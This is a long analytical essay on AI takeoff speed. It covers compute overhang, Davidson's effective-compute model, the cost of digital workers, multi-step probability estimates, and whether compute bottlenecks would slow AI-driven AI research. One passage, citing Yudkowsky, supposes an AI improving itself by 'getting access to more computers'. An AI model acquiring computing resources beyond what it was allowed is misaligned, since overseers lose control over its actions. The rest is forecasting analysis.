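*Future technology merger or trainwreck* (2011) quotes Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who predicted that year that AI would have a "massive hardware overhang". He expected the first AI to run on a computer several orders of magnitude faster than it needed. Moravec's forecasts seemed to support this. According to *Moore's Law*, a page on an unofficial fan wiki, he predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive by 2010, and he was almost exactly right about the growth of processing power. Human-level AI did not arrive by then, so by his estimate of the brain's processing power, software was already behind hardware.

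Since then, developers of leading models have had no spare hardware. They have increased the computation in their largest training runs about fivefold a year, and have bought new chips to do so. Moravec's threshold was the computation needed to run a mind, but training a model takes far more, and the hardware of 2010 was not sufficient for that.

The need for training produces another kind of overhang, because when training ends, developers can use the same chips to run copies of the model. Shulman and Sandberg assumed that if hardware is the limit, the first AI will use nearly all the computing power its developers can afford, leaving little for copies. This makes sense for an emulation, which needs no training. The computation used to train Grok 4 would run 16,000 copies for a year if each needs 1e15 FLOP/s, but only one copy for 58 days if each needs 1e20 FLOP/s. At the lower figure, even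 an AI that had to wait for enough computing power could start with a large population.

### Davidson's gap and speed

Davidson's model treats takeoff as a distance to cover at a certain speed. His summary for Open Philanthropy defines the effective compute of the largest training run as

software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent,

where "software" means how much the algorithms get out of each FLOP. The distance is the ratio between the effective compute needed to train AGI and the amount needed to train AI that could readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks. Takeoff time is roughly this gap, in orders of magnitude, divided by the number of orders of magnitude gained each year.

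Davidson's best guess for the gap is four orders of magnitude, or 10,000 times as much effective compute, but he thinks anything from one to eight is plausible. OpenAI used about 300 times as much computation to train GPT-3 as GPT-2, and he guesses that two more jumps of that size might cover the gap, which would make it about five orders of magnitude. An estimate based on brain size is smaller. People with 10% larger brains score about five IQ points higher, so a tenfold increase would add 120 points if the pattern held that far. A model ten times larger might take 100 times as much computation to train, which would make the gap two orders of magnitude. Neither method is much better than a guess, and Davidson says the evidence is weak.

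For the speed, he assumes that companies and governments will at some point "wake up" to what AI could earn. After that, he has worldwide spending on AI computation doubling every three years, FLOP per dollar also doubling every three years at first, and software doubling every 2.2 years. The largest run also takes a growing share of the world's AI chips, about twice as much each year, until it reaches a limit. (He writes "3X", but the 72% growth rate he uses is closer to twofold.) Effective compute rises by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year while that share is growing and by 0.4 afterwards. With an average of 0.5, the sum is

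4 ÷ 0.5 = 8 years.

Adding more detailed bottlenecks lengthens the forecast takeoff to 12 years, and letting AI take over part of research and the wider economy shortens it to five. Davidson then varied the inputs at random and got a median of about three years, with a tenth of the results under 0.8 years and a tenth over 12.5. His own best guess is also three years, with a wider range of 0.3 to 20.

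Running costs play little part in Davidson's forecast. The *Takeoff speeds report* estimates that a brain's worth of computation costs about $10 an hour, so he expects AI that can do a task to be cheaper than a person. He acknowledges that the first systems might be very expensive and that heavy demand could raise the price of chips. He considers the supply of chips the main limit on the number of copies. His expectation that AI will be cheaper therefore depends on a low estimate of the brain's computation.

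Training costs matter more. In Davidson's model, an AGI that is easy to train tends to arrive early and take off quickly, whereas Shulman and Sandberg expect early takeoffs to be gradual. They disagree because Davidson accounts for how much more developers could spend. If the largest training run uses a tiny share of the world's chips, a developer can quickly multiply the run's computation by buying or renting more of them. He estimated in 2023 that this share could still grow by three to four orders of magnitude, and that the remaining room for growth would shrink to one or two orders of magnitude by 2030. An unused budget can therefore have much the same effect as unused hardware, but developers can use up this room for growth only once.

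### The price of a digital worker

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, start after AI has become able to replace human workers. In their simplest model, which has no technological progress, the number of new digital workers each year is

money invested in them ÷ cost of one.

They estimate the cost of one from Carlsmith's 1e15 FLOP/s. A worker that runs at this rate performs about 3e22 FLOP a year, and a dollar of hardware supplied about 2e18 FLOP a year, so it costs about $15,000. An H100 costs about twice that. Suppose a worker needs one H100, at $30,000, and investors spend $1.1 trillion, or about 1% of the world's yearly output:

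$1.1 trillion ÷ $30,000 ≈ 37 million workers.

If a worker needs 1e20 FLOP/s instead, it takes 100,000 H100s and costs $3 billion:

$1.1 trillion ÷ $3 billion ≈ 370 workers.

Investment would also differ between the two cases. A digital worker that costs $30,000 and earns $25 an hour day and night would pay for itself in 50 days, leaving aside electricity. One that costs $3 billion would take almost 14,000 years, so nobody would buy even one except as an experiment.

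Erdil and Besiroglu also work out when digital workers would make the world economy grow by more than 30% a year, which they call explosive growth. If c is the cost of a worker and s is the share of output that people save and invest, the condition is

c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000.

If the hardware for one AI worker costs $15,000, explosive growth would require people to save 20% of output, an ordinary rate for a Western country. At $150,000, the cost if a brain does 1e16 FLOP/s, they would have to save all of it, so Erdil and Besiroglu consider explosive growth unlikely at 2023 prices on that estimate. But they expect hardware prices to halve every 2.5 years, in which case the cost would fall from $150,000 to $15,000 in about eight years, or from $3 billion to $15,000 in 44 years.

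High initial machine prices can delay rapid economic growth without making the transition to it gradual. In a 2001 model by Hanson, expensive machines first replace people only in the jobs where the machines' advantage is largest. As prices fall, machines take over most jobs, and growth rises from 4.3% a year to about 40%, close to the rate at which computing was improving.

The model leaves out several costs. A job that involves physical work also needs a robot, and an industrial welding robot costs about $100,000. Rising demand might also push up the price of chips. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that all the computing hardware in the world in 2023 could have run at most 100 million AI workers if each needed 1e15 FLOP/s, or 1,000 if each needed 1e20. Adding delays of a few years between investing and getting workers reduces growth only slightly, though. They put the odds of widespread automation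 followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

### Ten probabilities

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate how likely it is that AI will do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for $25 an hour or less by 2043. They list ten steps that must happen and give each a probability, assuming the steps before it succeed.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Developers invent the algorithms | 60% |
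| AGI can learn faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots | 60% |
| Production of chips and power expands enormously | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't prevent it | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| War doesn't prevent it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't prevent it | 90% |
| Depressions don't prevent it | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. It rises to 2.5% without the running-cost step, and to 5.4% without the step for chips and power as well. The two cost steps reduce the probability nearly 14-fold, but the other eight reduce it 18-fold, so Allyn-Feuer and Sanders would be pessimistic about 2043 even if computing were free and unlimited.

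The 16% combines two guesses. One is how much computation an AGI will need, with a 10% chance that it is 1e16 FLOP/s or less and another 10% for each further step of ten. The other is how much chips will improve. They give a 98% chance that computation per dollar will rise at least tenfold, 48% for a hundredfold, 8% for a thousandfold and 2% for ten-thousandfold. An AGI in the lowest group passes if chips improve tenfold, one in the next group needs a hundredfold improvement, and so on:

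0.1 × (0.98 + 0.48 + 0.08 + 0.02) ≈ 16%.

Most of the uncertainty is in the first guess, which is how much computing power an AGI would need. If every requirement were ten times lower, the total probability would be 26%, and if an AGI certainly needed no more than 1e16 FLOP/s, it would be 98%. If each AGI needed 1e21 FLOP/s, a large population of them would be impractical even with nearly free electricity. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders calculate that 100 million of them, at a gigawatt each, would use roughly as much power as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

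Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) point out that people easily overlook that a story can be improbable even when each of its steps is probable. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps guards against this mistake, but it also makes it easy to get a low number. Ten steps at 80% each give 11%, and a forecaster who splits two of them in half and slightly underestimates the probability of each part will get a lower answer without having learned anything.

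A well-known failure of this kind is Nate Silver's forecast of the 2016 Republican primaries. In August 2015 he listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive, gave him about a 50% chance at each, and multiplied these to get a roughly 2% chance of winning the nomination. Trump won it. A candidate who survives the first three stages is probably stronger than the forecaster thought, so the later stages should have been given higher chances. Yudkowsky calls this error the multiple-stage fallacy.

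Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipate both objections. They concede that a framework with ten factors is "almost fated to produce low odds", but say that they chose steps general enough to cover every path and that each probability is conditional. Some of the probabilities clearly are, since Allyn-Feuer and Sanders raise the risk of war and regulation in a world that is close to AGI.

The two cost steps show how hard this is. In the cases that pass the running-cost step, the paper's numbers imply a 63% chance that an AGI needs at most 1e16 FLOP/s. Such a low requirement would also make it much easier to produce enough chips. By the paper's account, manufacturing would be easy if AGI needed about 100,000 silicon wafers and nearly impossible if it needed a billion. So the 46% estimate for the manufacturing step is defensible only if a world economy of such cheap AGIs would still need a very large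 number of chips.

Some of the steps are also unnecessary for takeoff. AI doesn't need cheap robots to take over research done on computers, and removing the robot step as well raises the estimate from 5.4% to 9%. An AGI that wrote well-cited scientific papers but cost far too much for ordinary jobs would fail the $25 test, yet it might be worth its price in a laboratory. The 0.4% is the estimated probability of a rapid and complete change in the economy, so it is weak evidence about whether capabilities will rise quickly.

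### The forecasts against the record

With the same range of training requirements as Davidson's model, Cotra's method gives a median date of 2053 for transformative AI. Davidson's model gives an earlier date, 2043 for AGI, mainly because it adds research by AI systems and a faster rise in spending. In 2022, Cotra moved her own median to 2040. Readers can already check the yearly growth rates behind these forecasts. The table uses the estimates by Epoch AI and by Ho and colleagues from the section on training.

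| Yearly growth | Cotra | Davidson, after "wake-up" | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 1.3-fold | 1.4-fold | 2.8-fold |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.3-fold | 1.3-fold at first | 1.27-fold |
| Spending on the largest run | Up to about $200 billion, then 3% a year | 2.6-fold, later 1.3-fold | 2.4-fold |

Cotra and Davidson were about right on chips but greatly underestimated software progress. Davidson was also close on spending, though he expected such growth only after the wake-up. Both knew that algorithms had improved faster on benchmarks, but they chose a slower rate because they expected algorithmic progress towards AGI to be slower.

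The 14-fold yearly growth in effective compute came from both falling costs and rising spending, whose shares can be compared on a logarithmic scale, where multiplying becomes adding. Better algorithms account for 39% of the growth and cheaper chips for 9%. The remaining 52% comes from the fivefold yearly growth in physical computation, after subtracting the effect of cheaper chips. Growth in spending on training runs, which Epoch AI estimated directly, accounts for 33 of those 52 percentage points. The other 19 are unexplained, perhaps because the estimates cover different models and years.

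So progress was fast for both reasons, but cheaper hardware, the reason that people most often give, contributed least.

Davidson's best guess is that training AGI would take 1e36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and that training AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks would take 1e32. Five years of software progress at 2.8-fold a year would make Grok 4's training run equivalent to about 9e28 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. If the largest run, measured this way, grew 14-fold a year from July 2025, it would pass 1e32 in early 2028 and 1e36 in the second half of 2031. The second date is doubtful because that run would cost about $2.3 trillion.

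If spending on the largest run stayed at its 2025 level, the other two factors would still raise effective compute 3.6-fold a year, and it would reach 1e36 in 2038. That is before Davidson's median and well before Cotra's. The 2038 date may be too early, because software progress may slow if training runs stop growing.

AI capabilities have lagged behind this growth in inputs. Davidson calculates that AI would have to add about $500 billion a year to world output to have automated 1% of cognitive tasks. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about $33 billion at an annual rate. Customers may gain more than they pay, and other companies sell AI too, but the total gain is probably far below what automating 20% of cognitive tasks would bring. AI agents also still fail at most whole projects.

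These results fit Davidson's model, in which takeoff hasn't started by late 2026. They would also fit a future where effective compute keeps growing but AI still can't do whole jobs. They are good evidence against forecasts that relied on slow growth in spending or algorithms, but they don't yet show whether going from partial to full automation will take three years or thirty years.

### How long spending can rise

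Davidson assumes that spending on one training run could reach about 1% of world output, or $1.1 trillion. Starting from the $490 million for Grok 4 in 2025, spending would reach that limit in 2034 if it grew 2.4-fold a year. If spending has to supply all the growth in computation that doesn't come from cheaper chips, it must rise 3.9-fold a year and would reach the limit in 2031. Developers would reach it earlier if it applied to all their research computing, because final runs are only about a tenth of what a company like OpenAI spends on computing for research. In that case, they would reach $1.1 trillion in 2031 at the slower growth rate and 2029 at the faster one.

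AI development also needs funding. If Anthropic's revenue grew 2.4-fold a year, it would reach about $1.1 trillion in 2030, or 2% of what the world pays for labour. Customers would pay that much only if AI did much more useful work than it does now. Investors can cover the gap between revenue and costs for a few years, but not indefinitely.

Physical supply may limit growth before money does. Davidson expects world spending on AI computation to double only every three years, partly because chip factories take a long time to build. Spending on the largest training run has grown much faster than that, which is possible only while the run's share of the world's chips rises. A developer that already uses a tenth of those chips can increase its share at most tenfold, which would leave none for anyone else.

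The memory in AI hardware has grown more slowly than its arithmetic speed. By Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' figures, a server's FLOP/s rose 16-fold between Nvidia's V100 and its H100, two generations later, while the memory on each chip rose only fivefold. None of the three models includes memory as a separate limit, although memory can cost more than arithmetic when every copy needs its own. AI companies already compete with other buyers for memory. In December 2025 Micron, one of the three largest makers of memory chips, announced that it would close its consumer memory business to supply faster-growing customers such as data centres.

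Power poses a similar problem. The power needed for frontier training has doubled every year. Nine more years at that rate would take it from one gigawatt to about 500, roughly the average electricity use of the United States. That trend already accounts for more efficient chips. If the power supply stopped growing, efficiency gains of 40% a year would let computation grow only 1.4-fold a year rather than fivefold.

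A takeoff that starts soon could therefore be faster than one that starts later. If spending grows 2.4-fold a year, the largest run will cost about $5 billion in early 2028. If takeoff began then and enough chips and power were available, a developer could still raise spending about 200-fold before reaching 1% of world output, which would cover more than two of Davidson's four orders of magnitude. At the same growth rate, spending would reach that 1% by 2034, and all four orders of magnitude would have to come from better algorithms, cheaper chips and a larger economy.

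## Whether scarce compute would slow AI that improves AI

Once spending on training and the supply of chips stop growing quickly, most further progress has to come from better algorithms. People have found these so far, but an AI that could do AI research could look for them too. Each improvement it found would let the same chips run more AI researchers, who could find the next one sooner. If this loop were strong enough, AI that was expensive at first would soon become cheap, and premise 4 of the cost argument, that nobody will quickly remove the extra cost, would be false. This is the strongest reply to the cost argument because it applies even if AI is expensive at the start.

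### Progress without new chips

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine far better than people at all intellectual activities could design an even better machine, because designing machines is one of those activities. He thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, argued that this depends on the returns from using better thinking to improve thinking further. He compared the process to a nuclear reactor, where each neutron can split an atom and release more neutrons. The reaction grows if each neutron leads to more than one new neutron on average, and dies out if it leads to fewer than one.

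If returns are low, good ideas get so much harder to find that millions of artificial geniuses accomplish little more than one would. In Yudkowsky's version of this case, people remain cheaper to produce than AIs, much as supporters of the cost argument expect. If returns are slightly above the threshold, growth speeds up gradually across the whole economy. If returns are high, an AI improves enormously by rewriting its own software or getting access to more computers, "without the need to build new chip factories first".

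One argument for high returns is that human ancestors became much more intelligent without each step taking exponentially longer to evolve. This is weak evidence about software, because evolution could also enlarge the brain, whereas a better algorithm has to run on existing chips. Yudkowsky presented the size of the returns as an open problem.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure them. They asked what would happen if AI did all the work of improving AI software while the hardware stayed the same. In their simplest example, one AI writes one research paper a month. The first two papers double the efficiency of AI, so the same hardware can then run two AIs. The table shows what happens if each later doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, or one and a half times as many.

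| Doubling | AIs at work | Papers needed (3 times as many each time) | Months | Papers needed (1.5 times as many each time) | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but in the second the number of AIs grows faster than the difficulty. All its doublings together take

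2 + 1.5 + 1.125 + … = 2 ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 8 months.

Progress can't really become infinite after eight months. Physical limits would eventually slow it, though nobody knows how far those limits are above the first such systems.

Progress keeps accelerating only if each doubling of the total research done so far more than doubles software efficiency. Eth and Davidson call the number of efficiency doublings per doubling of research the *returns to software R&D*, so the returns must exceed one. If the returns were three and efficiency first doubled in a month, the next doubling would take 19 days and the one after that 12.

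Progress could be fast even if returns were low. With returns of 0.7, each doubling would take 35% longer than the last, but AI software would still improve about 30-fold in ten months. In his 2023 summary for Open Philanthropy, Davidson guessed that superintelligence would follow AGI in less than a year, mainly because AGI would multiply the effort going into software research more than tenfold.

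Heavy compute requirements could delay the start of the loop of AI improving AI. Eth and Davidson estimate that a company with enough compute to train a leading model can probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. But the first AI to match human researchers might need to run for thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one. Even ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people, until better algorithms reduced the compute required.

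### How large the returns have been

Decades of software research by humans give some idea of the returns. Eth and Davidson report Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 for image recognition, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI's central estimates for other software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists an estimate of 1.89 for language models, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21. Most of the central estimates are above one, but most of the ranges extend below it.

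Tadepalli argues that AI has to improve fast enough in two ways. *Efficiency* is how much work AI gets out of a given amount of computing power on tasks it can already do, and *capability* is the share of research tasks it can do. If only efficiency improves, people become the bottleneck. For example, if people must still do a tenth of the work and nothing can substitute for it, research can go at most ten times as fast, no matter how many AIs a company runs. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same computing power over more tasks, and total AI labour doesn't grow.

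For efficiency, he compares growth of about 2.5-fold a year with growth in research staff of about 2.4-fold. On a logarithmic scale these are 0.92 and 0.86, so the returns are

0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07.

For capability he uses the growth in METR's time horizons and gets 3.45. He then draws 200,000 sets of inputs from plausible ranges, and both conditions hold in 49% of them. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. The model covers only whether AI can replace human thinking in research, and leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training.

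The estimated returns could be too high for a related reason. If a company hired more researchers and gave them more chips, some of the progress came from the chips. Dividing all of the progress by the growth in staff attributes the chips' contribution to the researchers.

### The ceiling when experiments need chips

AI researchers usually have to train a model to find out whether a promising idea works. If every idea needs such a test, a million new researchers would mostly wait for chips. This would be a *compute bottleneck*, a limit on progress that is caused by scarce computing power and can't be removed by adding researchers, human or artificial.

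Economists often describe how well one input can replace another with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = (aK^r + (1 − a)L^r)^(1/r)

Here Y is research output, K is the computing power for experiments, and L is research labour, including AI labour. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters, and r sets how easily labour can replace it. If r is positive, more labour can always raise output. If r is negative, L^r shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and output approaches

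(aK^r)^(1/r) = a^(1/r) × K.

Suppose that a is 0.5 and that K and L both start at 1, so Y starts at 1 too.

| r | Output with 1,000 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.25 | 8.3 | 16 |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* treats Y as the pace of AI software progress, so the ceiling on Y is a maximum speed. Even a ceiling of 16 times the starting pace would allow a very fast takeoff, since research that would take ten years at the starting pace would take seven and a half months. With a ceiling of twice the starting pace, it would take five years.

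The maximum speed of research also rises in proportion to the computing power available for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year. If a company's computing power for experiments grew at that rate, its maximum research speed would too, so research would keep speeding up even with compute as the bottleneck.

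Forecasters can't simply assume that a, the weight on labour, is 0.5. If a laboratory had the same chips as a larger one but only a thousandth of the researchers, we could set its starting labour to 1 and a to 0.5. With r at −1, it could then never more than double its progress, even by hiring everyone at the larger laboratory, which is absurd. If we instead measure its labour in the larger laboratory's units, L is 0.001, its starting output is about 0.002, and its possible gain is about 1,000-fold. So the ceilings in the table apply only if labour and compute matter equally at the mix companies use today.

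### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily AI companies can substitute compute for labour, measured by the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − r). Limited compute puts a ceiling on progress if σ is below one (r is negative), but not if σ is above one (r is positive).

The data are 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies can easily use compute in place of researchers, they should have responded by using much more compute per employee, and they did. Each 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute went with a 2.58% rise in compute per employee, which makes σ 2.58 and r about 0.6. On this estimate, scarce compute would not stop an explosion.

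Whitfill and Wu then considered that researchers may need experiments nearly as large as the leading models. The price of a FLOP has fallen, but the models have grown so quickly that the price of one such experiment has risen faster than wages. When they allowed for this, they estimated σ at −0.10. In theory σ cannot be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers without also adding experiments cannot raise the speed of research above its starting level.

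The data are not good enough to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company and in every year. This assumption fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments in advance, and they acknowledge that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result. The first estimate is not secure either, because a different way of calculating compute prices lowers σ from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the dividing line.

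At r = 0, where σ is one, there is no ceiling, but extra labour helps less than it would if it could easily replace compute. Whitfill and Wu show that acceleration then requires the returns to research, multiplied by the weight on labour, to exceed one. That weight should roughly match labour's share of research spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing models. If so, the returns would have to exceed three, and nearly all of the central estimates are lower.

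### Smaller and better experiments

Researchers can often test an idea on a small model and extrapolate. If experiments a thousandth the size of a leading model are good enough, a company can run a thousand times as many. But Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed reduction in experiment size doesn't change whether progress keeps accelerating. To change that, researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating, as AIs doing the research perhaps would.

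Small experiments also miss improvements that work only in large models, and Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the past progress in algorithms depended on scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case in which capability is

C = min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T stays at 10, raising A from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100. Raising A any further achieves nothing until the company gets more compute.

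They also say this may be too pessimistic. Developers may have found algorithms that suit large models because they expected to train large models. With a fixed amount of compute, they would look for algorithms that make better use of it, as university researchers already do to some extent.

Better judgement could also reduce the number of experiments. If nine out of ten fail, a researcher who always picked the one that works would need only a tenth as many. That tenfold reduction is the most that better judgement about which experiments to run could achieve in this case.

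Eth and Davidson add that better algorithms reduce the compute that experiments need. If training a model of a given ability takes half as much compute, the same chips can run twice as many experiments, or finish each one in half the time. This could also ease another obstacle they discuss, that training each new generation of AI could take months. Whitfill and Wu don't count more efficient algorithms as a gain in frontier-sized experiments, because they improve the leading models and the experiments equally. Eth and Davidson's reply therefore depends on whether a useful experiment only has to match the leading model's ability at the start of the explosion or has to keep up as that model improves.

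A complete bottleneck seems unlikely, since companies learn from small experiments. But compute must be somewhat hard to replace, because a company like OpenAI spends most of its research compute on work other than final training runs. It would have little reason to do so if more careful thinking could easily replace experiments.

### What AI adds to AI research today

Companies have published several figures on how much AI contributes to their own research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes how AI went from chatbots that wrote short pieces of code to agents that write and edit whole files. *RSI Is the New AGI* cites Anthropic's figure for how much of its code Claude writes, and Willison (2026) reproduces a chart of OpenAI's spending on AI per researcher. Anthropic also published a post in September 2026 on measuring the pace of AI development. The figures for merged code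 and research decisions come from *When AI builds itself*, and OpenAI published the 100-fold figure when it launched GPT-5.6 in July 2026. Every figure in the table is self-reported.

| Company | Measure | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August |
| Anthropic | Share of its code that Claude writes | Under 5% before Claude Code, 80% in 2026 |
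| Anthropic | Lines of code merged per engineer per day | Up about 8-fold from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 |
| Anthropic | How often Claude beats human researchers at research decisions | 50% for 2025 models, 64% in April 2026 |
| OpenAI | AI spending for the median researcher | Near $0 a day in February 2026, about $600 in late August |
| OpenAI | Share of research compute that runs coding models | Up 100-fold in the six months to July 2026 |

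These figures show that AI companies use AI much more than they used to, but not how much faster they make discoveries. Code and spending are inputs to research, and an engineer can merge eight times as much code without having eight times as many good ideas. For the 26% figure, Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. Tadepalli notes that Anthropic divided its research into 378 categories and weighted them by staff time, but published only the totals, so outsiders can't check the individual ratings.

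Even with Claude leading 26% of research, the research could be going much less than twice as fast. If the work Claude leads took no staff time, and everything else took as long as before, the same staff would get through 1 ÷ 0.74 = 1.35 times as much. Claude presumably speeds up some of the remaining work too, so the true gain could be larger.

People's own estimates of how much AI helps them vary. Anthropic staff who used its Mythos Preview model reported a fourfold gain in productivity, while technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold. Such estimates can be very inaccurate. A 2025 METR study that measured experienced software developers' productivity directly found that AI had slowed them down.

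### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues combined the available evidence to estimate the strength of the loop. They multiply three quantities:

- the returns to research, which they put at one, because both the efficiency of algorithms and the inputs to research roughly tripled each year
- the increase in research effort from each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks
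- the response of AI capabilities to better algorithms, which they put at 6.5

The loop sustains itself if the product is greater than one, which requires each extra point on the index to raise research effort by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

To estimate how close companies are to a self-sustaining loop, they spread the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Each point added about 9%, since 1.09^16 is about 4. They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, and they think the fourfold figure is probably too high, which strengthens that conclusion. But they also think each point has been adding more over time, so an average since early 2025 could understate the loop's current strength.

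The conclusion also depends on how fast algorithms are improving. Besides the estimate of threefold a year, Cunningham and colleagues list one of tenfold a year that covers every kind of improvement. Using the tenfold estimate in their formula, with the other inputs unchanged, roughly doubles the returns to research and lowers the threshold from 15% to 7%, so a gain of 9% per point would be enough. If the true gain in productivity was only twofold, each point was worth about 4%, which is below both thresholds.

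Tests of AI agents on research problems give some support to the more cautious view. METR had six models try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers already compete to train quickly. According to The Decoder, the models started from a version that people had already made very fast, and each could spend up to $10,000. METR estimated from interviews and an AI model's assessment that each 1% speedup took people about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour, but it considers this figure very uncertain. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but Cunningham and colleagues report that their progress nearly stopped after they had spent a few thousand dollars per run.

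*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot quickly picks the apples it can reach, but running it longer doesn't help it reach the rest. In the NanoGPT test, the experiments were small and the agents had money left to run more, so a shortage of compute probably wasn't what stopped them. More capable agents could find improvements that these agents couldn't, and the cost of experiments might then matter more.

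The loop could also speed up for a while and then stall. Suppose half of the compute needed to train a model goes into one process and half into another, and AI can improve only the first. Even if AI cut the first process's compute to zero, training would still need half as much as before, and progress would then stop until somebody improved the second. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind, with the largest gains where checking results takes little compute, such as making existing code run faster. New network designs are harder to check because researchers may have to train a large model to see whether one works.
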